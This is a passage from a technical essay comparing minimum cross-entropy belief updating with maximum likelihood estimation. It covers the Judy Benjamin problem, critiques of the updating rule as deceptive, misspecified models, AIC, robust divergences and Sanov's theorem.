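McCutcheon instead simulated an officer whose beliefs drift as evidence arrives. The simulation resembles a poker game in which four players start with $250 each and repeatedly bet small random amounts. Each player's share of the money represents the officer's probability for one quadrant. McCutcheon recorded Blue's average share when the two Red players' money was split about 3 to 1 and Blue was still in the game. This average was about 0.527 in games of up to 75,000 hands and 0.492 in games of up to 250,000. The right probability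 for Blue can therefore be above or below 1/2, depending on how much evidence Judy thinks headquarters has.

Grove and Halpern also accept that other assumptions could lead to other answers. They doubt that any mechanical rule can replace thinking about where the information came from. Their analysis supports that view better than it supports the exact figure of 1/2.

### Defending a higher probability for Blue

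One argument for raising the probability of Blue is based on counting possibilities. We can divide the map into many small squares of equal size and consider every set of squares that contains three times as many from Red headquarters as from Red Second Company. A typical set would contain about half the squares in each quadrant without this restriction, but the restriction changes that to about 61% of the squares in Red headquarters and 20% of those in Red Second Company. The set still contains half the squares in Blue, which now make up 55% of the set.

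This supports an increase in the probability of Blue, but to 0.551 rather than 0.533. It also treats all the allowed sets of squares as equally likely, which is no easier to justify than Grove and Halpern's assumption about the officer's beliefs.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the reasoning behind 0.533 differently, arguing that Judy charitably assumes her informant's report leaves out nothing relevant. The odds within Red matter less if she is probably not in Red, so a report that gives only those odds is more likely to be complete if Blue is more probable. This makes the increase easier to understand, but it is hard to apply to the original story. The radio fails while the officer is still speaking, so Judy has good reason to think that the report is incomplete.

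### When someone can predict how their beliefs will change

The objection that Judy can predict the direction of her update applies to many cases besides hers. If someone has probabilities for what they will learn, their current probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they might have afterwards, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each one. Bayes' rule guarantees this. For the coin that is either fair or double-headed, the average probability that it is double-headed after one toss is ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × 0 = ½, the same as before the toss.

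Minimizing D(new‖old) violates this requirement even for simple averages. Suppose someone thinks outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and is about to learn their true average. Tilting gives probabilities in the proportions 1 : z : z², so the middle one is the geometric mean of the other two (the square root of their product). The geometric mean of two different numbers is less than their ordinary average, so the probability of outcome 2 falls below 1/3 unless the stated average is 2. Its expected new probability is therefore also below 1/3, whatever probabilities the person assigns to the possible messages, unless they are already certain that the average is 2.

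Minimizing D(old‖new), the divergence Douven and Romeijn chose, removes the predictable change in Judy's case but not in this one. It makes the middle probability the harmonic mean of the other two, which is even lower than the value Kullback's rule gives. For an average of 2.5, outcome 2 gets a probability of 0.226, compared with 0.268 under Kullback's rule.

*Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (Gaifman and Vasudevan, 2011) traces this criticism to Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony, who published a version of it in 1971. In 1973, Shimony extended it to the average of any quantity with at least three distinct values. Teddy Seidenfeld later proved the general result for messages like Judy's, which give the probability of B given A. If such a message changes someone's beliefs at all, the rule lowers the probability of A.

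A defender can reply that people need not have probabilities for which constraints they will learn. Friedman and Shimony thought this reply was promising. Gaifman and Vasudevan therefore offer an objection that does not require such probabilities. They call an updating method "deceptive" if, for some event, every possible message either lowers its probability or changes nothing. Someone who knows this and thinks a change is possible should already have a lower probability for the event.

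They also express the problem in terms of bets. Before the message, Judy gives Red a probability of 1/2, so she is willing to bet $1 on Red at even odds. After hearing odds of 3 to 1, she is willing to bet $1 against Red for a profit of 88 cents. If she is in Red, the two bets cancel. If she is in Blue, she loses $1 on the first and wins 88 cents on the second, for a net loss of 12 cents. With any stated odds other than even, she can lose money but never make any.

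Some philosophers do not think that bets made at different times reveal irrationality, since a person may have learned something else in between. Gaifman and Vasudevan respond with a similar set of bets that Judy would accept before hearing the message. The argument still requires her to know in advance what kind of message is coming. It is therefore strongest for someone about to read a particular average or conditional probability from a sheet of paper, and weaker for someone who receives an unexpected radio message.

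Not every update on an average is deceptive. Suppose three outcomes labeled 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely at first. Learning that the average is 2 raises the probability of outcome 2 from 0.333 to 0.346, while learning that it is 3 lowers it to 0.252. By Shimony's result, no probabilities over the possible averages can support the rule even in this case, so deceptiveness is the more serious of the two faults. Gaifman and Vasudevan's own example of a case that isn't deceptive, a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, is wrong, because faces 2, 4 and 5 have the same average as the whole die, 11/3, and their combined probability falls below 1/2 whatever other average one learns.

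A related problem is that someone who can choose which average to learn can also choose which way a probability can move. For an ordinary die, learning the average number of spots can only lower the combined probability of faces 2, 3, 4 and 5, or leave it at 2/3. If faces 1 to 6 are instead labelled 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3, learning the average label can only raise the combined probability of those same four faces, or leave it at 2/3.

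### Jaynes's response

In a reply to Friedman and Shimony, Jaynes agreed that the probabilities over probabilities in their argument were not well defined. He thought the solution was to state the propositions and the possible outcomes precisely enough to make a definite mathematical problem.

Gaifman and Vasudevan find a fuller answer in how Jaynes used maximum entropy. He used it to choose initial probabilities for an experiment when the constraints represented all the physical influences on it. He then updated those probabilities by conditioning on observations. If the results contradicted the predictions, he concluded that he had missed some physical influence, discarded the initial probabilities, and chose new ones with different constraints.

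Jaynes's treatment of a die shows why the choice of average need not be arbitrary. Makers hollow out the spots, which moves the die's center of gravity slightly away from the faces with more spots. Jaynes expected this to create differences in probability between opposite faces in the ratio 1:3:5 for the pairs 3 and 4, 2 and 5, and 1 and 6. The probabilities then change linearly with the number of spots, so the average number of spots has a physical meaning that the average of the rearranged labels lacks.

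This answers the charge of deceptive updating, because there are no earlier beliefs for the new probabilities to contradict. But it gives up minimum cross-entropy as a general way to revise beliefs. Judy already has probabilities for the four quadrants, and the officer's message does not describe all the physical influences on where she is.

Jaynes's approach also needs a rule for turning data into constraints. The usual rule treats the average of a sample as the true expected value. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (Uffink, 1996) argues that Jaynes's justification for this rule is unsatisfactory, and that the choice of rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. A sample average is itself an observation, so one could condition on it instead of using it as a constraint.

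### When can we ignore how the information was produced?

Grünwald and Halpern's paper, also called *Updating Probabilities*, compares simple updating rules with conditioning on having received a particular message. Even ordinary conditioning can give wrong results if someone ignores how the message was produced.

One puzzle involves three prisoners, a, b and c. Two of them will be executed, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be executed, and the jailer names b. If a simply rules out b's survival, a's own chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the jailer has to name b if c is to be spared, and can name either b or c if a is to be spared. Let s be the probability that the jailer names b when a is to be spared. Then a's correct chance of survival is s/(1 + s), which is still 1/3 if the jailer chooses at random (s = 1/2).

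Ignoring the jailer's method would be safe only if s = 1. In general, it is safe to condition on the content of a message if every outcome compatible with the message was equally likely to produce it. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". It always holds if the possible messages never overlap, as when a test reports exactly one of several separate categories. It can also hold for overlapping messages, but Grünwald and Halpern show that this requires strict limits on how the messages arise.

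Jeffrey's rule has a similar condition. If a report gives new probabilities for several separate groups of outcomes, all outcomes in the same group must have been equally likely to lead to that report.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that no such general condition exists for minimum cross-entropy updating. They consider two overlapping events and two possible reports, each stating a probability for both events. In some reports, one of the stated probabilities already follows from updating on the other, so Jeffrey's rule is enough. Unless both reports are of this kind, minimum cross-entropy updating disagrees with full conditioning, however the reports are produced. With more possible reports, the two methods can agree, but only in isolated cases.

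This limits the rule more than the Judy Benjamin problem does, because it applies to plain statements about the probabilities of events. But Grünwald and Halpern identify an important exception. When the constraint is an observed average of many independent draws, minimum cross-entropy updating gives almost the same answer as full conditioning, and they note that many of the rule's successful applications are of this kind.

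## What does maximum likelihood estimation minimise?

Maximum likelihood estimation, which R. A. Fisher established in the 1920s, minimises the KL divergence D(data‖model). A statistician chooses a family of models, such as all coins with a constant chance of heads, and picks the member with the highest likelihood. This method varies the second distribution in D(p‖q), whereas minimum cross-entropy updating varies the first.

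### From likelihood to KL divergence

Suppose ten tosses of a coin produce seven heads. The empirical distribution, written p̂, gives each outcome its observed frequency in the sample, which here is 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. Let q_θ be the model with parameter θ, and let x₁, …, xₙ be n independent observations. The average log-likelihood is

(1/n) log [q_θ(x₁) × … × q_θ(xₙ)]
= (1/n) Σᵢ log q_θ(xᵢ)
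= Σₓ p̂(x) log q_θ(x)
= −H(p̂,q_θ)
= −H(p̂) − D(p̂‖q_θ).

The first step turns the logarithm of a product into a sum. The second groups equal observations, so that an outcome making up 70% of the sample gets a weight of 0.7. The third applies the definition of cross-entropy, and the fourth splits cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence. The θ with the highest likelihood therefore has the lowest cross-entropy. It also has the lowest KL divergence, because H(p̂) depends only on the data. D(p̂‖q_θ) is the forward KL divergence, since the data distribution p̂ comes first.

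| Model's chance of heads | Likelihood of the ten tosses | Cross-entropy (nats per toss) | KL divergence (nats per toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.00222 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.00048 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

*Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy II* (Kumar and Sundaresan, 2014) writes the same identity as a ratio. The likelihood under any model q_θ, divided by the likelihood under p̂, equals exp(−n D(p̂‖q_θ)). For the fair coin, this ratio is exp(−0.82), or 0.44. If 100 tosses had produced 70 heads, it would be 0.0003.

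These likelihoods are for one particular sequence of heads and tails. Someone who records only the number of heads must multiply them by the number of possible orders, which is 120 for seven heads in ten tosses. The factor is the same for every model, so the estimate doesn't change. Shlens (2014) shows in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* that in large samples this factor cancels the entropy term, so minus the log-probability of the counts, divided by n, approaches the KL divergence. For the fair coin, this is 0.214 nats per toss for seven heads in ten tosses and 0.086 for 700 in 1,000, compared with a divergence of 0.082.

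For continuous data, such as exact lengths, the sample's KL divergence from any smooth density is infinite because the sample is a set of isolated points. The average of −log q_θ(xᵢ) is still finite, so the statistician minimises that instead.

### Why bell-curve noise leads to least squares

Someone weighs an object three times and gets 9, 10 and 14 grams. They assume that the readings follow a bell curve centered on the true weight μ, with standard deviation σ. The surprisal of a reading x is then

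−ln q(x) = (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

For any fixed σ, only the first term depends on μ, so the μ that minimises the average squared error also minimises the average surprisal. That μ is the mean of the readings, 11 grams. If σ is also unknown, the σ² that minimises the average surprisal is the average squared error around that mean, 4.67.

A different assumption about the noise leads to a different loss. The Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x − μ|/τ), has a sharper peak than a bell curve and produces extreme values more often. If the noise follows this distribution, surprisal rises in proportion to the absolute error, and the estimate of μ is the median, 10 grams. Someone who chooses squared error for convenience is therefore acting as if the noise followed a bell curve.

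Squared error also appears in the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) calculates this divergence as (μ₀ − μ₁)²/(2σ²), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the means. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the divergence is half a nat.

### Predicting one quantity from another

Often the aim is to predict y from some input x, such as rain from air pressure. The statistician then maximizes the average of log q_θ(y|x) over the observed pairs. By the chain rule, this minimizes

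Σ p̂(x) D(p̂(y|x)‖q_θ(y|x)),

which is the KL divergence for y, averaged over the inputs in the sample. The model doesn't need to give any probabilities to the inputs themselves, so a forecaster can learn how pressure affects rain without knowing how often the pressure is low.

If the model for y is a bell curve centered on a + bx, maximum likelihood is ordinary least-squares regression. For the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), it gives the line y = 0.5 + 2.5x. If y is a category, the same method trains a classifier.

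### What the estimate approaches as data accumulate

Let p be the distribution that the data come from. For any fixed θ, the average surprisal under q_θ approaches H(p,q_θ) as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. If p is in the family, H(p,q_θ) is smallest when q_θ = p, by Gibbs' inequality. We would therefore expect the estimated distribution to approach p.

This argument has a gap, because the law of large numbers applies to each θ separately, while maximum likelihood compares all values of θ on the same sample. Suppose the model draws each observation with equal probability from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 or from a second normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. If the second distribution is centred on one observation and its standard deviation shrinks towards 0, the density at that observation grows without limit, while the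 first distribution keeps the density at every other observation above a fixed positive level. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, however large the sample. In practice, statisticians set a lower limit on the second standard deviation.

Three conditions are usually enough to close the gap:

- the observations are independent draws from p, or at least obey a law of large numbers;
- only one θ minimizes D(p‖q_θ);
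- in large samples, the average surprisal is close to its limit for all θ at once, which mathematicians call uniform convergence.

Shalizi, reviewing a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White, notes that White relies heavily on the third condition and extends the theory to dependent observations. The second condition fails if, for example, someone writes a coin's chance of heads as a × b, because the data can determine the product but not a or b. The fitted distribution still approaches the true one, which is enough for prediction but not for a scientist who wants to know a.

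*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) cites the standard result that, when all d outcomes have positive probability, 2n D(p‖p̂) approaches a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom as the sample size n grows. The mean of that distribution is d − 1, so the divergence is typically around (d − 1)/(2n) nats. After 1,000 letters from Shannon's four-letter source, this is 0.0015 nats per letter.

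### When every model in the family is wrong

A model is misspecified when its family of distributions does not contain p. The argument from the law of large numbers still applies, except that the smallest possible D(p‖q_θ) is above zero. Under the conditions above, the estimate approaches the value of θ that minimises D(p‖q_θ). Statisticians call this value the pseudo-true parameter.

Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, trace the result to Peter Huber, who proved in 1967 that the estimate converges even when the model is wrong. Hirotugu Akaike then identified the limit as the point of smallest KL divergence. In his 1973 paper, Akaike also reversed the usual reasoning by starting from the goal of a small KL divergence from the truth, as de Leeuw explains in a 2011 commentary with the same title as the paper, *Information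 Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*. The average log-likelihood estimates the part of that divergence that depends on the model, so maximum likelihood is a practical way to seek a small divergence.

White developed the theory further in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) and separately credited Berk, who had taken a Bayesian approach to the question.

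For example, suppose the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, but a statistician models them as the number of successes in two independent trials, each with success probability θ. This binomial model gives them probabilities (1 − θ)², 2θ(1 − θ) and θ². Its cross-entropy is

H(p,q_θ) = −ln θ − ln(1 − θ) − ⅓ ln 2,

which is lowest at θ = 1/2. The estimate therefore approaches (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The cross-entropy there is 1.155 nats, compared with an entropy of ln 3, or 1.099, so the model has a permanent excess of about 0.057 nats per outcome. More data will not reduce it. A code built for this model would waste about 82,000 bits on a million outcomes. To remove the excess, the statistician needs a larger family, such as one that allows any three probabilities.

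### What a wrong model can still get right

The fitted binomial model has the correct average, 1, but its variance is 1/2, while the true variance is 2/3. So it gives the correct expected total for many outcomes but understates how much that total varies.

Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a wrong likelihood to estimate means correctly in large samples. The normal distribution satisfies it and the Laplace distribution does not. If waiting times for a bus are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, both distributions have the wrong shape, but a fitted normal distribution will be centered close to the mean, while a fitted Laplace distribution will be centered near the median, 6.9 minutes.

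The usual formulas for the uncertainty of an estimate can also fail, because they assume the model is right. Suppose the gaps between buses average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, and someone fits an exponential distribution to 100 gaps. The estimated rate is about 0.1 buses per minute, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of 0.01. Stanford's lecture derives the sandwich estimator, which uses the observed spread of the data. It gives 0.002, so the usual formula overstates the uncertainty by a factor of five. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the usual formula would understate the uncertainty by a factor of three.

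But a better standard error doesn't correct the model. The fitted exponential distribution still predicts that almost 10% of gaps will be shorter than a minute, although such short gaps would be very rare for buses this regular. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes more generally that an analyst cannot use a sandwich estimate to determine whether the pseudo-true parameter is the quantity they wanted.

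When the model predicts y from x, the pseudo-true parameter also depends on which inputs occur. If y = x² plus noise, the best straight line has a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a slope of 3 for inputs from 1 to 2. A line fitted on the first range will make large errors on the second, even with unlimited data. A correct model avoids this problem because the same θ is best for every input.

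*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from the convergence result that the likelihood approach is advisable even for misspecified models. That seems right for predicting well, as judged by log loss, on data like the sample, but it is too strong when the aim is to learn a particular quantity, since the model closest in KL divergence can still be wrong about it.

### Outcomes missing from the sample

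If the family contains every distribution over the outcomes, the maximum likelihood estimate is p̂ itself. An outcome missing from the sample then gets probability zero, and the cross-entropy on future data is infinite if that outcome is possible.

A sample of 100 letters from the four-letter source has about a one in 630,000 chance of not containing the letter D. This small chance is enough to make the average of D(p‖p̂) over all possible samples infinite. The divergence in the other direction, D(p̂‖p), is always finite, because an outcome with probability zero never turns up in a sample.

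The simplest remedy is to add one to every count before calculating the frequencies. With n observations and d possible outcomes, an outcome seen N times gets probability (N + 1)/(n + d). Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this rule for two outcomes by starting with a prior under which all distributions are equally likely and averaging the probabilities over the posterior. The average takes into account that an unseen outcome may be possible. Taking the highest point of the posterior instead would give the maximum likelihood estimate again.

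The table shows the results for a sample of ten letters with five As, three Bs, two Cs and no Ds. The last column uses Krichevsky and Trofimov's rule, which adds one half to each count.

| Letter | True probability | Maximum likelihood | Add one | Add half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.458 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.208 |
| D | 0.125 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
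| KL divergence from the truth (nats) | | infinite | 0.046 | 0.078 |

Adding one does better here because D is fairly common. If D had a probability of one in a thousand, adding half would be better.

For the add-one rule, the average divergence over all samples is at most ln [1 + (d − 1)/(n + 1)], whatever the true distribution is. With four letters and a sample of ten, the bound is 0.24 nats. Mourtada points out that a bound on the average reveals little about unusually bad samples. He proves that adjusting the amount of smoothing to the required confidence level can give a better guarantee for nearly all samples.

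Smoothing works poorly when there are many more possible outcomes than observations. Suppose a sample has 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 32,000, and we add one to each count. At least 31,000 words never appeared in the sample, and together they get at least 93.9% of the probability. A prior that treats all distributions as equally likely describes language badly, because a few words are very common. Mourtada therefore also studies rules that use the data to decide how much to smooth.

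### Why the loss on the training sample is too low

A fitted model usually does better on the data used to fit it than on new data, because it also fits random variation in the sample. Akaike found a simple estimate of this difference in performance.

Suppose a statistician tosses a fair coin 100 times, gets 55 heads, and estimates the chance of heads as 55%. The fitted model's cross-entropy is lower than the true model's on the sample, by D(p̂‖p) = 0.005 nats per toss, but higher on new tosses, by D(p‖p̂), which is also 0.005. Over 100 tosses, each difference is about half a nat, so the fitted model looks about one nat better on the sample than it would on new tosses.

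That sample is typical. If the observed share of heads is f, both divergences are close to 2(f − ½)². The average of (f − ½)² over many samples of n tosses is 1/(4n), so each divergence averages about 1/(2n) nats per toss, or half a nat over the whole sample. (This ignores the tiny chance that all the tosses land the same way, which makes one of the divergences infinite.) The total does not depend on n, because the average divergence per toss shrinks in proportion as the number of tosses grows.

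A model with k parameters has k directions in which the fit can follow accidents of the sample, and each contributes about half a nat to both differences. The total is k nats. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, corrects for this:

AIC = −2 × (highest log-likelihood) + 2k.

The factor of 2 is a convention. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood of the whole sample by more than one nat.

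The difference between sample loss and future loss also has a third part, which depends on how surprising the sample is under the best model in the family. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (Kitagawa, 2025) shows that this part averages zero but varies more as the sample grows. An AIC value by itself can therefore be a poor estimate of future loss. Comparisons between models on the same data are more reliable, because a sample that is surprising under one model is also surprising under similar models.

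Like cross-entropy itself, AIC can rank models but cannot show how close the best one is to the truth.

### Where Akaike's correction fails

The penalty of one nat per parameter assumes that the family contains, or nearly contains, the true distribution. Kitagawa tested this penalty by simulation, fitting a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The table gives the average gap, in nats over the whole sample, between the log-likelihood of the sample and that of future data, which AIC always takes to be 2.

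| Observations | Data from a bell curve | Data from a Laplace distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.27 | 3.87 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 3.57 |
| 1,600 | 2.01 | 3.50 |

Laplace data contain more extreme values, which make the estimated standard deviation less stable. Takeuchi's 1976 correction replaces k with a number that depends on the true distribution, which is 3.5 here. But in practice one has to estimate that number, and with 25 observations the estimates averaged only 2.6. The better correction is therefore least reliable for small samples, where the gap matters most.

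AIC and Takeuchi's formula can also disagree when the binomial model is compared with one that allows any probabilities for 0, 1 and 2, and so has two parameters instead of one. In a sample of 12 outcomes, four of each kind, the larger model has a log-likelihood 0.68 nats higher. AIC requires a gain of more than one nat for the extra parameter, so it selects the binomial model. But the true outcomes are more variable than the binomial model allows, so Takeuchi's formula subtracts 4/3 nats from that model's log-likelihood instead of 1. The larger model then needs a gain of only 0.67 nats, and Takeuchi's formula narrowly selects it. With 30 outcomes, ten of each, the gain is 1.7 nats and both rules select the larger model.

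AIC can also select too many parameters. A useless extra parameter still raises the log-likelihood by more than one nat in about 16% of large samples, and more data does not reduce that percentage. De Leeuw reports that when Akaike reanalyzed a time series, AIC selected a model that predicted each value from the previous 65, while the original analyst had used four. This matters more to someone who wants to identify the true model than to someone who wants good predictions, because an unnecessary parameter lowers the log-likelihood of a new sample of the same size by only about half a nat.

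De Leeuw thinks the most natural justification of AIC is its connection with cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. Cross-validation needs more computation than AIC but makes fewer assumptions about the model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* adds that the theory behind AIC requires fewer parameters than observations, which excludes many neural networks.

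### Outliers

Suppose nine weighings of an object average 10 grams and someone types the tenth as 100. The maximum likelihood estimate under a bell curve is the mean, 19 grams, which is far from every reading. A reading's surprisal rises with the square of its distance from the curve's center, so moving the center from 10 to 19 grams lowers the surprisal of the bad reading by more than it raises the total surprisal of the other nine.

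This also results from minimizing forward KL, which does not account for errors in the data. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference*, call maximum likelihood "notoriously nonrobust" for this reason.

One remedy is to choose a noise distribution that makes large errors less surprising. With Laplace noise, the estimate is the median, which stays close to 10. Another is to keep the bell curve but replace KL divergence. The density power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, is

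∫ [q^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) p q^α + (1/α) p^(1+α)] dx,

where α is a positive number that the statistician chooses. As α approaches 0, it becomes D(p‖q), and at α = 1 it is the integral of (p − q)².

At the minimum, each observation is weighted in proportion to q^α, its density under the fitted model raised to the power α. For a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the estimate is then a weighted average of the readings. With α = 0.5, a reading three standard deviations from the center has about 11% of the weight of a reading at the center. If the scale's standard deviation is 1 gram, the reading of 100 has practically no weight, and the estimate is close to 10. A second, worse solution exists near 100, where the nine good readings have almost no weight, so a computer search should start from a value such as the median.

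The drawback is lower accuracy when the data do follow the model. Matching the large-sample accuracy of maximum likelihood for the center of a bell curve takes about 1% more observations with α = 0.1, about 19% more with α = 0.5 and 54% more with α = 1. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) also finds very small losses of accuracy at low α for models that predict y from x.

A single bad reading can move the mean arbitrarily far, but *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) reports that, in a special class of models with a known scale, half the data must be contaminated to do the same to the density power estimate of the center. Other divergences weight the observations differently. *Projection Theorems of Divergences and Likelihood Maximization Methods* (Gayen and Kumar, 2017) compares three families, all of which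 include maximum likelihood as a limiting case.

None of these methods can distinguish a mistake from a rare but genuine event. *Robust and efficient estimation for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2025) applies the density power divergence to flood records from the UK. If the largest flood on record is a measurement error, reducing its weight improves the estimate. If the record is correct, that flood may be the most useful observation for deciding how high to build a flood wall, and a method that gives it little weight could lead to a wall that is too low.

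## When do minimum cross-entropy updating and maximum likelihood agree?

Suppose an outcome can be 1, 2 or 3, and 20 independent draws give four 1s, two 2s and fourteen 3s. The average is 2.5. Someone who started with equal probabilities could update them to match this average by minimum cross-entropy, or ignore them and fit a model to the counts by maximum likelihood. The two methods give the same answer if the family of models consists of all the exponential tilts of the old distribution. With other families they usually differ.

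| | Minimum cross-entropy updating | Maximum likelihood estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The old distribution q | The observed frequencies p̂ |
| Chosen | A new distribution p that satisfies the constraint | A model q_θ from the family |
| Quantity minimized | D(p‖q) | D(p̂‖q_θ) |
| Argument that varies | The first | The second |
| Information | A condition on the new probabilities, such as an average | A sample of outcomes |
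| Result | For a stated average, a tilt of the old distribution | The member of the family closest to the observed frequencies |

### How often a source shows the wrong frequencies

One question lies behind both procedures. If outcomes follow q, how likely is it that n draws show some other frequencies p?

Shlens's result about counts gives the answer for large samples, where the probability is roughly exp(−nD(p‖q)).

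The 20 draws have 581,400 possible orders. Under the uniform distribution each order has probability 1/3²⁰, so the chance of these counts is about 1 in 6,000. The formula gives exp(−20 × 0.297), or about 1 in 380, which is too high because exp(nH(p)) overestimates the number of orders. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, prove that the error is at most a factor equal to the number of different sets of counts that n draws can produce, which is 231 here. The error matters less in large samples. For 2,000 draws with the same frequencies, the exponent is 594, and the error changes it by at most 14.5.

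Sanov's theorem (1957) extends the formula to a range of frequencies. The chance that n draws average at least 2.5 is the sum of the chances of all the frequencies with such an average. Each of these chances falls exponentially as n grows, and the sum soon depends almost entirely on the frequencies whose chance falls most slowly. Here those are (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), which have the smallest D(p‖q), 0.197, so the sum falls roughly as exp(−0.197n).

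A statistician using maximum likelihood holds the observed frequencies fixed and chooses the q that makes them most probable. In minimum cross-entropy updating, the statistician instead holds q fixed and chooses the most probable frequencies that satisfy the constraint.

Bavaud (2009), in *Information Theory, Relative Entropy and Statistics*, accordingly treats the first argument of D as data and the second as a model. Bavaud compares how D handles zeros in each argument to testing theories about crows. One white crow refutes "all crows are black", but a thousand white crows do not refute "some crows are black".

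### What an average reveals about the draws behind it

Suppose someone knows that n draws came independently from the uniform distribution, and then learns that their average was 2.5. All sequences with that average are equally likely, so ordinary conditioning only requires counting them. With two draws, the sequence must be (2, 3) or (3, 2).

| Number of draws | Chance that a given draw was 1 | Chance that it was 2 | Chance that it was 3 |
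|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.612 |
| Limit | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

The limit is the distribution p\* that minimum cross-entropy updating gives. This is an example of the conditional limit theorem, also called the Gibbs conditioning principle. *A General Conditional Large Deviation Principle* (2021) credits van Campenhout and Cover with an explicit proof for the case where the sample average is known. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives a version that also covers bounds, such as an average of at least 2.5. *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced* explains that, in the limit, any fixed number of the draws also behave like independent draws from p\*.

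*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) connects this result to Sanov's theorem with an identity that is exact for any n:

−(1/n) ln P(average is 2.5) = D(p\*‖q) + (1/n) D(μ‖p\*ⁿ).

Here μ is the distribution of the whole sample given its average, and p\*ⁿ is the distribution of n independent draws from p\*. For 20 draws, the left side is 0.301 nats, of which D(p\*‖q) accounts for 0.197. The rest shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a long sample with this average differs very little, per draw, from independent draws from p\*.

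Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, cites the theorem as an example of how the two methods can give similar results. The theorem also explains the exception Grünwald and Halpern found, in which updating on an observed average almost agrees with full conditioning.

But the theorem justifies the update only for draws in the sample. Suppose a die is known to be fair, and a friend reports that a very long series of throws averaged 4. Minimum cross-entropy updating raises the probability of a six from 0.167 to 0.247. This is the right probability for one of the throws in the series. The next throw still has a one-in-six chance of being a six, because the die is fair. Bavaud, who uses the same example, describes the updated distribution as a reconstruction of the data rather than a model of the die. (The probabilities printed there for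 a five and a six, 0.25 and 0.30, are too high, since they make the total 1.09.)

If someone is not sure that the die is fair, the average is also evidence about the die, and they need prior probabilities for the different ways it could be loaded. The theorem does not supply those probabilities. It also does not apply to the Judy Benjamin problem, because the officer's message was not an average of draws.

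The theorem also requires a single closest distribution. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair and learns that the results of a long series of tosses had a variance of 0.16. As in the earlier example, the share of heads must be 20% or 80%, and here both are equally likely. Each toss then has a 50% chance of being heads, but any two tosses have a 34% chance of both being heads, rather than the 25% they would have if independent, so the tosses can't be described as independent draws from a single distribution.

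### Why matching the average maximizes likelihood

The conditional limit theorem applies when the source is known. Minimum cross-entropy updating and maximum likelihood agree in a second way, which holds for samples of any size and doesn't require a known source.

Take the old distribution q and tilt it by every possible λ. This gives an exponential family, with members

q_λ(x) = q(x) exp(λf(x)) / Z(λ).

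For a sample in which f has the average F, the average log-likelihood of q_λ is

Σ p̂(x) ln q(x) + λF − ln Z(λ).

The first term does not depend on λ. The slope of ln Z(λ) is the average of f under q_λ, so the slope of the whole expression is F minus that average. The likelihood is therefore highest when the model's average equals the sample's average, which is the same condition that determines λ in minimum cross-entropy updating. The table shows this for the 20 draws, with f(x) = x and a uniform q.

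| λ | Model | Model's average | D(data‖model), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 2.00 | 0.297 |
| 0.5 | (0.186, 0.307, 0.506) | 2.32 | 0.128 |
| 0.834 | (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | 2.50 | 0.099 |
| 1.2 | (0.065, 0.216, 0.718) | 2.65 | 0.129 |

Csiszár and Shields prove the same result with a more general form of the Pythagorean identity. Let p be any distribution with the stated average, and r any member of the exponential family. Then

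D(p‖r) = D(p‖p\*) + D(p\*‖r).

The earlier proof for the old distribution still works, because p\* is a tilt of every member of the family.

Both procedures follow from this identity. If p is the observed distribution and r varies, the right side is smallest when r = p\*, so p\* is the maximum likelihood estimate. If r is the old distribution and p varies, the right side is smallest when p = p\*, so p\* is also the minimum cross-entropy update.

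For the 20 draws and the uniform distribution, the identity is

0.2968 = 0.1974 + 0.0994.

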